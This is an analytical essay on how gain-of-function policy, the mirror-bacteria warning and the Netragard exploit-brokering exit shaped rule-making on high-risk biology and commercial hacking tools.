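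The 2026 policy could have a different result because it is broader and has no planned end. Scientists might also seek private money at home before looking for a laboratory overseas. According to the policy itself, only a new law could stop all privately funded work. Institutions that take federal money for life sciences must report their privately funded projects of this kind every year, while those that take none are only strongly encouraged to set up similar controls. The ban also excludes purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organization on the government's list of concerns.

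### What a funder can demand of a foreign laboratory

The US government has no authority to inspect a foreign laboratory at will, but it can offer a grant with conditions. A laboratory that wants the money must accept them, and if it breaks them the funder can withhold the next payment, recover money or refuse future grants. Often the grant goes to an American organization, which passes part of it to a foreign partner and is responsible for making sure the partner complies.

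NIH funded the Wuhan institute through a New York nonprofit called EcoHealth Alliance. As a condition of the grant, the institute had to stop and report if any of its hybrid viruses grew to more than ten times the level of the original virus. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported a result that should have triggered this condition. EcoHealth disputed that. NIH relied on the researchers to report their own results and had nobody in the laboratory to check.

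By then NIH had suspended the grant. It asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks through EcoHealth in November 2021 and again in January 2022, but never received them. American grant rules gave NIH grounds to ask, since they generally require a recipient to keep its records for three years after the final financial report and to let the funder examine them for as long as the recipient keeps them. NIH ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022, and in 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years.

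NIH therefore still had the right to see the records after the payments ended, but it had little power to enforce that right. An American university that refused would risk its other grants and might face a lawsuit. The Wuhan institute was losing its American money anyway and answered to the Chinese government. NIH says that the viruses in this project were too different from the one behind COVID-19 to have produced it, and nobody has established how the pandemic began. But outsiders could have learned more from the notebooks about what the laboratory had been doing.

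Officials have since taken two approaches. In countries that the government distrusts, they are giving up all the influence that comes with funding. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign organizations there, and for such research in other countries without adequate oversight. The notice covered even unfunded collaborations. The 2026 policy goes further and forbids funding any life sciences research in a country of concern. These restrictions keep American money out of dangerous projects, but they also leave American scientists with fewer colleagues who could tell them what laboratories in those countries are working on.

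Other parts of the policy give funders more power over laboratories. An agency can fund potentially risky research abroad only after judging whether the laboratory's oversight is adequate by American standards. Grant agreements must also make compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to sue recipients who certify something untrue. In October 2026 NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers thought conflicted with the program's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The scientists could accept the condition or go without the money. A funder loses most of this power once a laboratory no longer expects another grant.

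### The cost to readiness

The American Society for Microbiology, now called ASM, objects that the ban will leave the country less able to deal with outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that he would rather spend money on safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the hospital infection specialist Shahbaz Salehi argues that nobody can prevent threats without studying the pathogens that pose them. Another specialist, Brenna Doran, asks which gap in existing safeguards the new review body is supposed to fill. Kawaoka made a similar case for the research in 2013, saying that nature already posed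 the risk and that the real danger was not doing the research.

The government replies that the policy doesn't affect preparedness work. The policy includes a statement that it doesn't prohibit developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons, and the health department promises to keep supporting vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote that some categories of research are too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

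These positions are partly about different experiments. For work like the ferret studies, the benefit depends on whether a list of worrying mutations helps health agencies spot a dangerous strain in time. Lipsitch and others have long doubted this because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains. They also argue that safer methods can answer many of the same questions. The government's case is fairly strong here, since a single escape could cause more deaths than the research would ever prevent.

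For the larger group of projects that officials have suspended, ASM has the better argument. Scientists who study drug resistance or immunity often work with agents that could never start a pandemic. The assurance about countermeasures doesn't help them much if they can't predict how a reviewer will classify their work, and a mistake could bar them from new federal grants for up to five years. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The policy's text doesn't prove that motive, but the policy could easily have that effect.

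### Whether defending the work cost virologists their authority

The government's 2026 policy is a ban that virologists' main professional society opposes. Virologists had kept doing the research, or had returned to it as soon as they could, and had attended meetings about it for more than a decade. If the argument for staying were right, this should have given them a lot of influence over the policy. Some critics think virologists brought the ban on themselves by defending risky experiments for so long that the public stopped trusting them.

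*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, an analysis of the H5N1 controversy, reports that Fouchier announced his result at a conference as the success of a "stupid" experiment. He called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make," and alarming headlines followed. When he later assured people that the work was safe, they could compare that assurance with his earlier description.

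Ben Snyder, of a biosecurity center at Texas A&M University, comes closest to the critics' argument in Think Global Health's *A Bio-Responsibility Strategy for Gain-of-Function Research Oversight*. He writes that many pathogen researchers defend the status quo when they feel their authority is threatened, and warns that more defensiveness could polarize the issue further. He wants them to help design stricter oversight and accept compromises. His advice fits the persuasion experiments, in which people found speakers more credible when they argued against their own interest. But he doesn't measure how much trust virologists lost, or whether defensiveness caused the loss.

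COVID-19 is a more obvious cause. Snyder notes that most Americans believe the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and the White House has endorsed that view. After that, any field that made viruses more dangerous would have come under suspicion, whatever its members had said in 2012. Government scientists then added to the suspicion by arguing over a definition. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Epstein explains that Paul meant any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only work that required special review. Fauci's answer was defensible under the rules, but it must have sounded evasive to many viewers.

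Scientists who had urged restraint did not end up in charge either. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a fierce critic of the research, called the 2025 order a "major step" in an email to Reason, but other critics complained that it didn't ban funding at once. Lipsitch, who had called for limits since at least 2014, found the final policy too uncertain. If scientists reliably gained influence through restraint, he should have been able to get clearer definitions.

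Virologists have still lost some control over the rules. Under the 2017 framework, the health department reviewed projects that its own agency wanted to fund. The new review body must include experts in law enforcement and national security as well as biology, and its members must have no conflicts of interest. The White House has the final say on how each agency carries out the policy. Scientists who continued to make enhanced pathogens kept their knowledge current, but by 2026 that work would make it hard for them to qualify for a seat on the review body.

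## The scientists who stopped work on mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists said that nobody should make mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical microbes made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some of the scientists had once hoped to build one. Flu researchers, by contrast, had insisted that their work should continue when they paused their ferret experiments in 2012. Within two years of the 2024 statement, private funders, a UNESCO committee and the US government had all opposed creating mirror bacteria.

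### How a mirror bacterium could evade immune defenses

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand, a property chemists call chirality. Both forms contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Living things mostly use just one form of each molecule. For example, the amino acids in their proteins are left-handed, and their DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed DNA.

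Handedness matters because the molecules in a body recognize one another by shape. In 1992 chemists in California made both mirror-image forms of an HIV enzyme that cuts proteins, and each form cut only material of the matching handedness, as McCarty and Moorhouse recount in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (2024). Immune cells detect bacteria in a similar way, with receptors that fit particular bacterial molecules, most of which have a handedness. The receptors might not fit the molecules of a mirror bacterium, so the cells might not react to it.

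Antibodies might not make up for this. Before the body makes antibodies against a bacterium, immune cells usually cut up its proteins and present the pieces to other immune cells, but the body's enzymes have trouble cutting mirror proteins. Outside the body, the viruses and single-celled predators that keep bacteria in check also depend on the handedness of the bacteria's molecules.

The evidence is indirect, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to test. McCarty and Moorhouse report that mice injected with mirror proteins made no detectable antibodies, but mice did make them against the ordinary versions. They also describe people born without one of two proteins that pass on the immune system's first signals, about 40% of whom die before adulthood despite vaccines, antibiotics and advanced care. The comparison is imperfect because ordinary bacteria can feed on the body's sugars, and an early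 mirror bacterium probably couldn't use most of them.

Critics also point out that some of the complex sugars on bacteria already occur in both forms, and that the immune system can recognize both. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group behind the warning, said in *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (Harvard Magazine, 2025) that mirror bacteria would escape immune surveillance completely or almost completely. The group's technical report was more careful and used "may" and "possible" hundreds of times.

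### The 2019 grants

In February 2019 some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research for the US government. Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, reports that they settled on mirror bacteria as a strong candidate. They thought such microbes might reveal how life began, or make drugs that the body wouldn't attack. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who builds synthetic cells, remembers that everybody there thought the idea was cool, and that the group included no immunologists or specialists in infectious disease.

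NSF then funded a team led by Neal Devaraj of the University of California San Diego and Farren Isaacs of Yale. The other named members were Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, Irene Chen and Jonathan Karr. The team's stated aim was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells."

Reports put the money at either $3 million or $4 million, apparently because NSF made two awards. Grantome, a database that reproduces federal grant records, lists $2,814,014 for San Diego from September 2019 to August 2023. Neurotree's *Farren Isaacs* lists a separate award to Yale for the same project. San Diego's announcement, Dillon's *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis* (2019), gave the total as $4 million, and Particle.news' *Scientists Renew Push to Ban 'Mirror Life' Research After New Warning* puts it at nearly that much, so Yale's share must have been a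 little over $1 million.

Accounts of the scientists' change of mind often pair Adamala with Michael Kay, a biochemist at the University of Utah, but Kay was not a named member of the NSF team. His own laboratory's long-term goal was to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, as a step towards a complete mirror organism. Chinese and German agencies funded mirror biology too.

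### What changed their minds

The first warnings came from people who weren't trying to build mirror life. When the mirror HIV enzyme appeared in 1992, two chemists at Purdue University, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, wrote that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack by normal life. They advised anyone who planned to make it to expect trouble from the public, politicians and other scientists. Hardly anyone followed up on their warning for about 25 years.

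In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks that included mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt described his worries over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist and infectious disease specialist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't find one, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he asked afterward.

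Relman and Szostak then worked with a group of scientists, including Adamala, who set out to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be an existential threat. Adamala ended up accepting it. She told Ornes she was embarrassed that she hadn't raised the risks first. Glass changed his mind in early 2024, after Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him and went through the arguments.

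The argument for staying relies on researchers' expertise, but those working on mirror bacteria had missed the main danger. The NSF project set aside effort to study ethical and environmental risks, and San Diego planned a bioethics panel, but the danger lay in immunology, which wasn't the team's subject. Timothy Hand, an immunologist who later joined the warning, was unworried at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the immune steps that precede antibody production.

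The scientists who had worked on building mirror bacteria were needed to judge whether anyone could make them. In *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Adamala told Scientific American that she could list everything that would have to happen to make them. That judgment was separate from estimating the bacteria's effects, much as building a bomb at Los Alamos was separate from estimating its effects.

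### What they gave up

Adamala and her colleagues mainly gave up a goal and the chance of more money to pursue it, which is less than the headlines suggested. The San Diego award had ended more than a year before they published their warning. NSF lists papers from it on making proteins in test tubes, building artificial membranes and how life came to use molecules of one handedness. None reports anything close to a mirror cell.

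They kept working in synthetic biology. In 2026 the Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science, gave Devaraj $1,050,000 to develop protocells, simple compartments meant to grow and divide somewhat like cells. Their exit was partial by the definitions used for the other cases.

Changing position was still hard in one respect. Two scientists who co-wrote the warning said in Think Global Health that some members of the group had spent years working towards the technology. Glass told Ornes that the discussions made him feel ill, because he realized that much of his last 20 years' work could help cause a catastrophe. He was speaking against his own interest, which probably made the warning more persuasive than the chemists' letter of 1992.

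### From a warning to a funding rule

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published the warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors included Kay and four of the five scientists named on the NSF project, all but Karr. They wrote that no one should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, NSF, NIH, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments.

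The paper bound nobody, and neither did most of what followed. In February 2025 scientists met at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had agreed in 1975 to restrict some of their own experiments. Participants signed an appeal against mirror life, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist. The appeal took the same position as the former builders' paper and was also non-binding. The 1975 restrictions had more force because in 1976 NIH turned them into rules for the scientists it funded.

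UNESCO's bioethics committee then recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board issued a brief on the risks. Both were advisory, so no country has to act on them. The scientists who had stopped work on mirror bacteria contributed to both most visibly through the published analysis, though Glass says the group had also briefed the UN directly.

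Funders have more power over laboratories. Sloan and several other American funders have said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, though this binds only those who want their money. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 and published the proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology*, in 2026. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that researchers behind the warning helped to found, had requested the workshop, so those researchers had put the subject on the academies' agenda. But workshop proceedings only record what participants said, and the academies make formal recommendations through a different kind of study. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues went further and urged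 the government to start on legislation and treaties. Their co-author Matthew Nicotra had also signed the *Science* paper.

The strongest measure is the US government's July 2026 policy on high-risk biology, since scientists who ignore its restrictions on mirror organisms can lose their federal grants. The former builders may well have influenced it, because mirror organisms don't exist and scientists had given little serious thought to their dangers before this group did. The group also briefed the White House and NIH in 2024, although a different administration wrote the policy. It is much harder to say whether Esvelt, Relman and the immunologists could have managed without the builders. The failure of the 1992 warning suggests that outsiders alone get less attention, but mirror molecules were also far more primitive then, and no foundation was paying people to follow up the chemists' letter.

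### Ting Zhu's objection

The best-known scientist to argue against broad limits is Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China. His laboratory has gone further than most in making mirror-image molecules, including mirror versions of the enzymes that copy DNA and those that transcribe it into RNA. Zhu (2025) made his case in *Nature* just before the academies' workshop.

Zhu opposes creating dangerous mirror organisms, and he thinks a ban on making harmful molecules or life forms of either handedness should be uncontroversial. He objects that the discussion had moved abruptly from distant risks to limits on basic research, and he uses his own laboratory's progress to show how distant those risks are. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest single chain anyone had reported. It had been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome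 since 2016 and was still years away. Even that ribosome would make only short chains and small proteins. A bacterium needs hundreds to thousands of different components, all correctly folded and assembled, and nobody has assembled a self-replicating cell even from ordinary biological parts.

Zhu argues that mirror molecules are already useful. The body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them only mildly, so researchers are developing dozens as possible drugs. A mirror ribosome could make such drugs much faster than chemists can. Mirror DNA could store information for longer than ordinary DNA, and mirror enzymes might break down plastic without quickly decaying themselves. He also says that if a danger as remote as mirror life justified a moratorium on basic research, people could demand similar restrictions in computer science, physics and many other fields.

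He would instead wait for a checkpoint, the creation of the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness from biological parts. Making a mirror version of that cell would be much harder, so he expects governments to have time to write rules after the checkpoint. By then scientists would also know more and might have developed mirror enzymes that could detect or destroy mirror organisms.

The weak point of Zhu's checkpoint is that it's unclear how much time would be left after it. McCarty and Moorhouse think most of the difficulty is in making any artificial cell, and that once someone has done so, others could apply the same methods to mirror parts. If they are right, the delay after the checkpoint depends on how many mirror parts scientists have made by then, and Zhu's own laboratory is making them. The UN board also noted in its brief that progress with mirror molecules could make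 a mirror microbe cheaper to create. Zhu's figures suggest that the delay would still be long, but they are based on how fast chemists could work up to 2025, and a faster method would shorten the delay.

### Who is heard on where to draw the line

Adamala would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome. She thinks getting from there to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a large gap between a machine that makes small proteins and a living cell. Both have worked on the underlying technology, so both are informed, though she left and he stayed. A strict rule would hurt Zhu's work, and he declared competing interests in *Nature*. Adamala has staked her reputation on the danger and would presumably like to be proved right.

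Companies also have a say. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes objections from two people whose firms develop mirror-image drugs. Sven Klussmann of Aptarion Biotech told *Nature* that it was too early to restrict research, and David Van Valen, who founded Aizen Therapeutics, called most of the concerns overblown. They could be right, but they also have products to protect. The other side has commercial interests too. BBC Science Focus reports that Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins.

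Other skeptics have no obvious product at stake. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror organisms will arrive soon or be dangerous and ranked them "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. He still wants the discussions to continue. Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist who criticized the 2026 policy on pathogens, called the concerns very theoretical and said bans on research or funding would be premature.

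People who favor limits are better organized. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund gets money from Coefficient Giving and Sloan, and its head, James Smith, is another of the 38 authors. The fund asked for the academies' workshop and supported Moorhouse while he researched his article with McCarty. That article suggested that a law might ban mirror DNA or RNA longer than, say, 1,000 units. Zhu's laboratory had already used a mirror enzyme to make mirror RNA 2,900 units long, so such a law would have prohibited research the laboratory had already published. Zhu has joined more than a dozen researchers who are drawing up voluntary limits that would apply to molecules of either handedness.

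So far the rules mostly reflect what Adamala and Zhu agree on. UNESCO's committee asked for a moratorium on mirror cells, and Sloan refuses to fund work that leads to a mirror microbe. NSF has awarded Matthew Lakin at the University of New Mexico $400,000 for research on mirror DNA. The US policy doesn't single out ribosomes, though it might require extra review for a mirror ribosome if officials decided that it could lead to an organism. The scientists who stopped have helped to get mirror organisms ruled out in several places, but they have not yet persuaded rule-writers to draw the line where Adamala wants it. Detailed technical knowledge matters most in deciding where that line should be.

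They probably still have that knowledge. Only two years have passed since the warning, and Adamala, Devaraj and Glass specialize in synthetic cells, which anyone making a mirror bacterium would have to master. Their knowledge of mirror molecules is less secure. Biochemists at Kay's university made a mirror protein of 312 amino acids in 2014, but Zhu's group has since made longer ones and will be the first to know what its mirror ribosome can do. In ten years, people who want a limit on mirror ribosomes could be relying on Zhu for the facts about them.

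### Why leaving was unusually easy

Nobody had made or sold mirror bacteria by 2024. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published in November 2026, confirms that they still don't exist and estimates that scientists might be able to develop them in 10 to 30 years. A ban therefore took nothing away from a customer or a working laboratory. Mark Davis, an immunologist who signed the warning, told Stanford University (2024) that thinking about mirror life so early could prevent it completely. Something like face search, which the police already use, is much harder to prohibit.

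The funding was also small. The two NSF awards came to less than half of Clearview's 2025 contract with US immigration authorities, and the San Diego team's money had already run out. Few laboratories could attempt the work, and most of the scientists who had openly wanted to do it signed the warning together, as did George Church and Craig Venter, two of the most famous people in synthetic biology. If Adamala had left alone, NSF could have given the next grant to one of her former partners. But nearly all of them left, and even Zhu opposed creating a dangerous organism, so there was no obvious replacement.

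That could change once the organism is easier to make. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports Church's warning that someone "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work. In the same article, Glass imagines a drug company that builds mirror life, promises to keep it contained and asks the public to trust it. Such a company wouldn't need Sloan's money or a federal grant, so current funding rules would do little to stop it. Glass has since called for laws against creating mirror organisms.

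## An exploit broker quits, and who then writes the rules on hacking tools

Hacking tools, unlike mirror bacteria, already have plenty of buyers. Many of the best-paying buyers are governments, which also write the rules on these tools. In July 2015 Netragard, a small American security company, stopped trading in the software flaws that the tools depend on and gave ethics as one of its reasons.

### How the zero-day trade works

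An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Someone who finds such a flaw can report it to the maker, perhaps for a reward, or sell it to somebody who wants to use it.

Selling usually pays better. Netragard acted as a broker, matching researchers with buyers and handling the sale. In a post defending its business, it wrote that two well-known programs, which bought flaws to give their customers early warning, paid researchers an average of $500 to $5,000. Netragard's own bidding started at $10,000.

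A zero-day exploit loses most of its value once the software's maker fixes the flaw, which could happen the day after the sale. Tsyrklevich's *Hacking Team*, a study of one buyer's leaked emails, found that buyers protected themselves by paying in installments. Netragard's contract split any price above $40,000 into three payments of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the buyer owed less if a fix came before the last payment. On a $100,000 exploit, a fix soon after the first installment could cost the seller almost $50,000. Both sides therefore gain if the flaw stays secret, while the software's users remain exposed to anyone else who finds it.

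### Netragard closes its program twice

Netragard's founder, Adriel Desautels, started brokering exploits around 2000. He first gave it up in 2008 because his buyers had become too slow, according to Dark Reading's *Big Bucks Bug-Brokering Program Shuttered*. The average time to complete a deal had grown from a month or less to four months. One buyer took seven months, and by then the flaws had been fixed and the exploits were worthless. Desautels worried that researchers who had lost their broker might sell to criminals instead, which is the replacement argument applied to his own exit.

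He had reopened the program by October 2013, when Netragard began working with Hacking Team, a company in Milan that sold surveillance software to police forces and intelligence agencies. Netragard advertised that it sold only to American buyers, so Hacking Team at first used a US company as its representative, and Netragard knew about this arrangement. Tsyrklevich found that Hacking Team bought one exploit through Netragard, for $80,500, down from an asking price of $100,000.

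In July 2015 unknown attackers published 440 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal data, according to Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day*. Threatpost reported that the files showed the company's customers included Egypt and Ethiopia, although it had denied dealing with such governments. On July 9 Desautels ended Netragard's relationship with Hacking Team and said he had tightened the vetting of buyers. About ten days later he closed Netragard's exploit brokering program.

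He wrote in Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* that the breach had proved the company could not adequately check new buyers' ethics and intentions, and that he found Hacking Team's customer list appalling. He also mentioned politics and a wish to focus on penetration testing, in which clients pay a firm to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research* (Lemos, 2015) quotes him as saying that Netragard couldn't control Hacking Team's ethics or rely on its contracts.

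Desautels still favored developing and selling zero-day exploits ethically. He wanted regulation that would hold the people who buy and use them accountable, much as he thought American gun laws did. He wrote that Netragard would probably revive the program if the market were "correctly regulated," which left him to judge whether that condition had been met.

The closure was weak evidence that Netragard acted on principle. Brokering was a minor part of its business, and it stopped only after the leak embarrassed it. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had already reported in 2012 that someone had used Hacking Team's software against activists in the United Arab Emirates. In an email that Tsyrklevich dates to March 2015 and Lemos to 2013, Desautels told Hacking Team, "We do understand who your customers are." He later said he hadn't known the full list. Netragard's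 earlier post had argued that brokers must vet buyers thoroughly, but also that what customers did with an exploit was "none of our business." A regulator would therefore have had reason to value Desautels's knowledge of the trade more than his moral judgment.

Desautels's knowledge doesn't seem to have given him a role in writing the rules. Neither he nor Netragard appears among the participants listed at the 2024 launch of the Pall Mall Process, the main international effort to write rules for commercial hacking tools. Journalists kept consulting him, though. In 2019 he told Nicole Perlroth, "I always said when this business got dirty, I'd get out" (*Dirty Business*, Perlroth, 2021). Tsyrklevich writes that Desautels later restarted the program, but gives no date or evidence.

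### The market after Netragard

Chaouki Bekrar, the founder of the French exploit company VUPEN, launched a new exploit buyer, Zerodium, in the same week that Netragard's closure made the news, as Threatpost reported. He must have planned it before Netragard quit, so it was not a response to the closure, but it gave researchers who had sold through Netragard another buyer almost immediately. By 2019 Zerodium was offering up to $2.5 million for a way into Android phones.

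It's harder to say whether the replacement was less careful. Bekrar said in 2012 that VUPEN sold only to democracies, a looser rule than Netragard's, which was to sell only to Americans. But Netragard had broken its rule, and its closure removed only one of Hacking Team's suppliers. Another American firm, Endgame, had already left the market without citing ethics. According to Vice, it called exploits "a crummy business to be in."

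Hacking Team survived too. A new owner took it over in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs, and in 2025 the security company Kaspersky linked its spyware to attacks in Russia and Belarus. The wider market has grown. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) described 435 connected companies, people and other entities in 42 countries. In October 2026 Apple warned users in 99 countries that spyware might have targeted them (Starks, 2026, *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections*).

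Brokers are still hard to regulate. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls the secrecy of brokers and resellers a gap in current policy, and another Atlantic Council report recommends that the US government sponsor a broker. Desautels had spent some 15 years as a broker, so he could have helped people trying to close the gap. But the leaked emails made public much of what he knew about prices, contracts and buyers, which few outsiders had known because brokers were secretive.

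### An export rule that caught the wrong people

When Netragard quit, officials were already writing rules for hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement that IBM later wanted countries to use to control facial recognition. Its members agree by consensus on lists of weapons and sensitive technology, and each country turns the lists into its own law. In December 2013 the members added systems connected with "intrusion software," largely because Hacking Team and a competitor, Gamma International, had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments.

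The negotiators wanted to control the systems that governments use to deliver and run spyware. People involved in the talks told Just Security that they had not meant to restrict exploits that researchers use for legitimate purposes. But the text also covered technology for developing intrusion software, which a careful lawyer could read to include a description of how to exploit a flaw. A researcher might then need an export license to warn a software maker in another country.

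In May 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version of the controls. Companies would have needed a license to export the listed items almost anywhere except Canada, and the bureau planned to refuse most applications for products with zero-day capabilities. The bureau received almost 300 comments. Google's export lawyer, Neil Martin, warned that the rule could leave billions of people "persistently less secure." The rights group Privacy International supported the aim of the controls, but it too asked for clearer wording, protection for researchers, and limits that depended on who would use a product and for what.

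Desautels told Lemos that the arrangement was so broad that it effectively made owning or disclosing a zero-day impossible. The negotiators had not intended to go that far, but many researchers read the text in a similar way. News of Netragard's closure came out just as the comment period ended on July 20. The timing was excellent for getting attention, but Google and hundreds of others were already making the same complaint.

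The bureau shelved its draft, and in 2016 the US government went back to the other members to change the 2013 text. From June, its delegation included Katie Moussouris and Iain Mulholland, two security practitioners known for getting flaws fixed rather than for selling them. Moussouris had created Microsoft's first program for rewarding people who report flaws, then founded Luta Security, which advises organizations on handling such reports. Mulholland was chief technology officer at the software company VMware, according to The Parallax's *Uncertain future for Wassenaar ‘cyberweapons’ agreement under Trump*.

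Moussouris described the work at a conference, according to the security company Pindrop. She had to explain to officials which activities their text restricted by accident and which it missed, and the group once spent hours arguing over a hyphen. Late in 2016 some countries grew hesitant, and the members put off most of the problem for another year.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members agreed on a revision in December 2017. Moussouris wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that the new text exempted cross-border sharing to report flaws or respond to attacks. It also made clear that the controls didn't cover ordinary software updates. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the change, because security companies also need to exchange the tools that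 criminals use to control networks of hijacked computers.

This is good evidence of influence, because Moussouris and Mulholland attended the drafting meetings and the members adopted exemptions for the activities the two had come to protect. It also supports the premise that technical rules need people with current expertise, since officials with too little of it had written a 2013 text that covered the wrong people. But the expertise didn't have to come from anyone who sold exploits. Almost 300 commenters had demanded changes, so the US might have won similar exemptions with other advisers, though perhaps less precise ones.

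The practitioners narrowed an export control, but they probably didn't weaken the safety norm, because the exemptions helped defenders and left the controls on spyware systems in place. Those controls depended on governments' willingness to use them. Tsyrklevich complained in July 2015 that Italy had let Hacking Team export freely even after the rules took effect in Europe. The following spring, Italy revoked the company's general license, so Hacking Team had to apply for permission for each sale outside the European Union.

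The United States did not issue its own rule until October 2021, according to *Intrusion Preclusion* (2021), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A new exception in the rule lets companies export without a license in many cases, but not to certain foreign government customers, or when they have reason to know that someone will use the product on a computer without its owner's permission. This is fairly close to the buyer-focused regulation Desautels wanted, but Privacy International had also asked for it, so the resemblance is weak evidence of his influence.

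### Who attended the Pall Mall Process

The second rule-making effort covers the market for hacking tools and services. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 with governments, companies, academics and campaign groups. *The Pall Mall Process* (UK government, 2025) lists 14 participants from industry, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, the testing firms NCC Group and MDSec, and HackerOne, which runs reward programs for people who report flaws. Moussouris's Luta Security also took part. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, did not take part.

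Sellers became more involved as the process went on. Thales, a French defense company, joined NCC Group and others at the second conference, in Paris in April 2025. These were still not the companies whose products had caused the concern, but NSO had begun to engage with the process, according to sources quoted in The Record's *As spyware market continues to expand, diplomatic Pall Mall Process*. In November 2025 Britain and France opened a private consultation on guidelines for industry and invited companies in the trade to respond (UK government, *UK and France seek views on commercial cyber intrusion industry practices*, 2025). techUK (2025), a British trade association, also described offensive cyber firms as participants.

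*Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that the organizers received 68 responses, 27 from private companies. Critics worried that NSO could use the process to repair its reputation and get relief from sanctions. Diplomats replied that they would not consult companies under sanctions, subject to restrictions for irresponsible conduct or facing legal proceedings in participating countries. The list of respondents is private, so outsiders can't check how many exploit brokers or spyware sellers contributed.

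Excluding the worst companies makes it harder for them to weaken the text, but also gives them less reason to follow it. Panagiotopoulos notes that the governments of Israel and India, where several important vendors are based, do not participate either.

### What the Pall Mall documents require

The process has produced two main documents, neither of them binding. Governments agreed on the first in April 2025, and 27 countries have since signed it. In that document, the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), they say they will limit exports to a specific user with a defined and lawful purpose, and they promise to explore "Know Your Customer" requirements for companies that sell to governments. Both ideas are close to what Desautels wanted in 2015, but governments have promised only to explore the second, which is far from the accountability he asked for.

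The second document, the guidelines for industry, came out on November 11, 2026. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, among them Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that under the guidelines companies should vet customers, build in safeguards, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse, but need only "consider" remedies for victims. A company that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty under them, though governments could refuse to buy from it or deny it export licenses.

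*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that Access Now, a digital rights group, and other campaigners had wanted the guidelines to go further, with mandatory kill switches, more transparency and stricter checks on customers. They didn't get the mandatory kill switches, but Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank that has taken part since the launch, said that earlier versions focused more on national security and that the final one balances it better with human rights. If she is right, organizations that have never sold an exploit probably helped to change the text.

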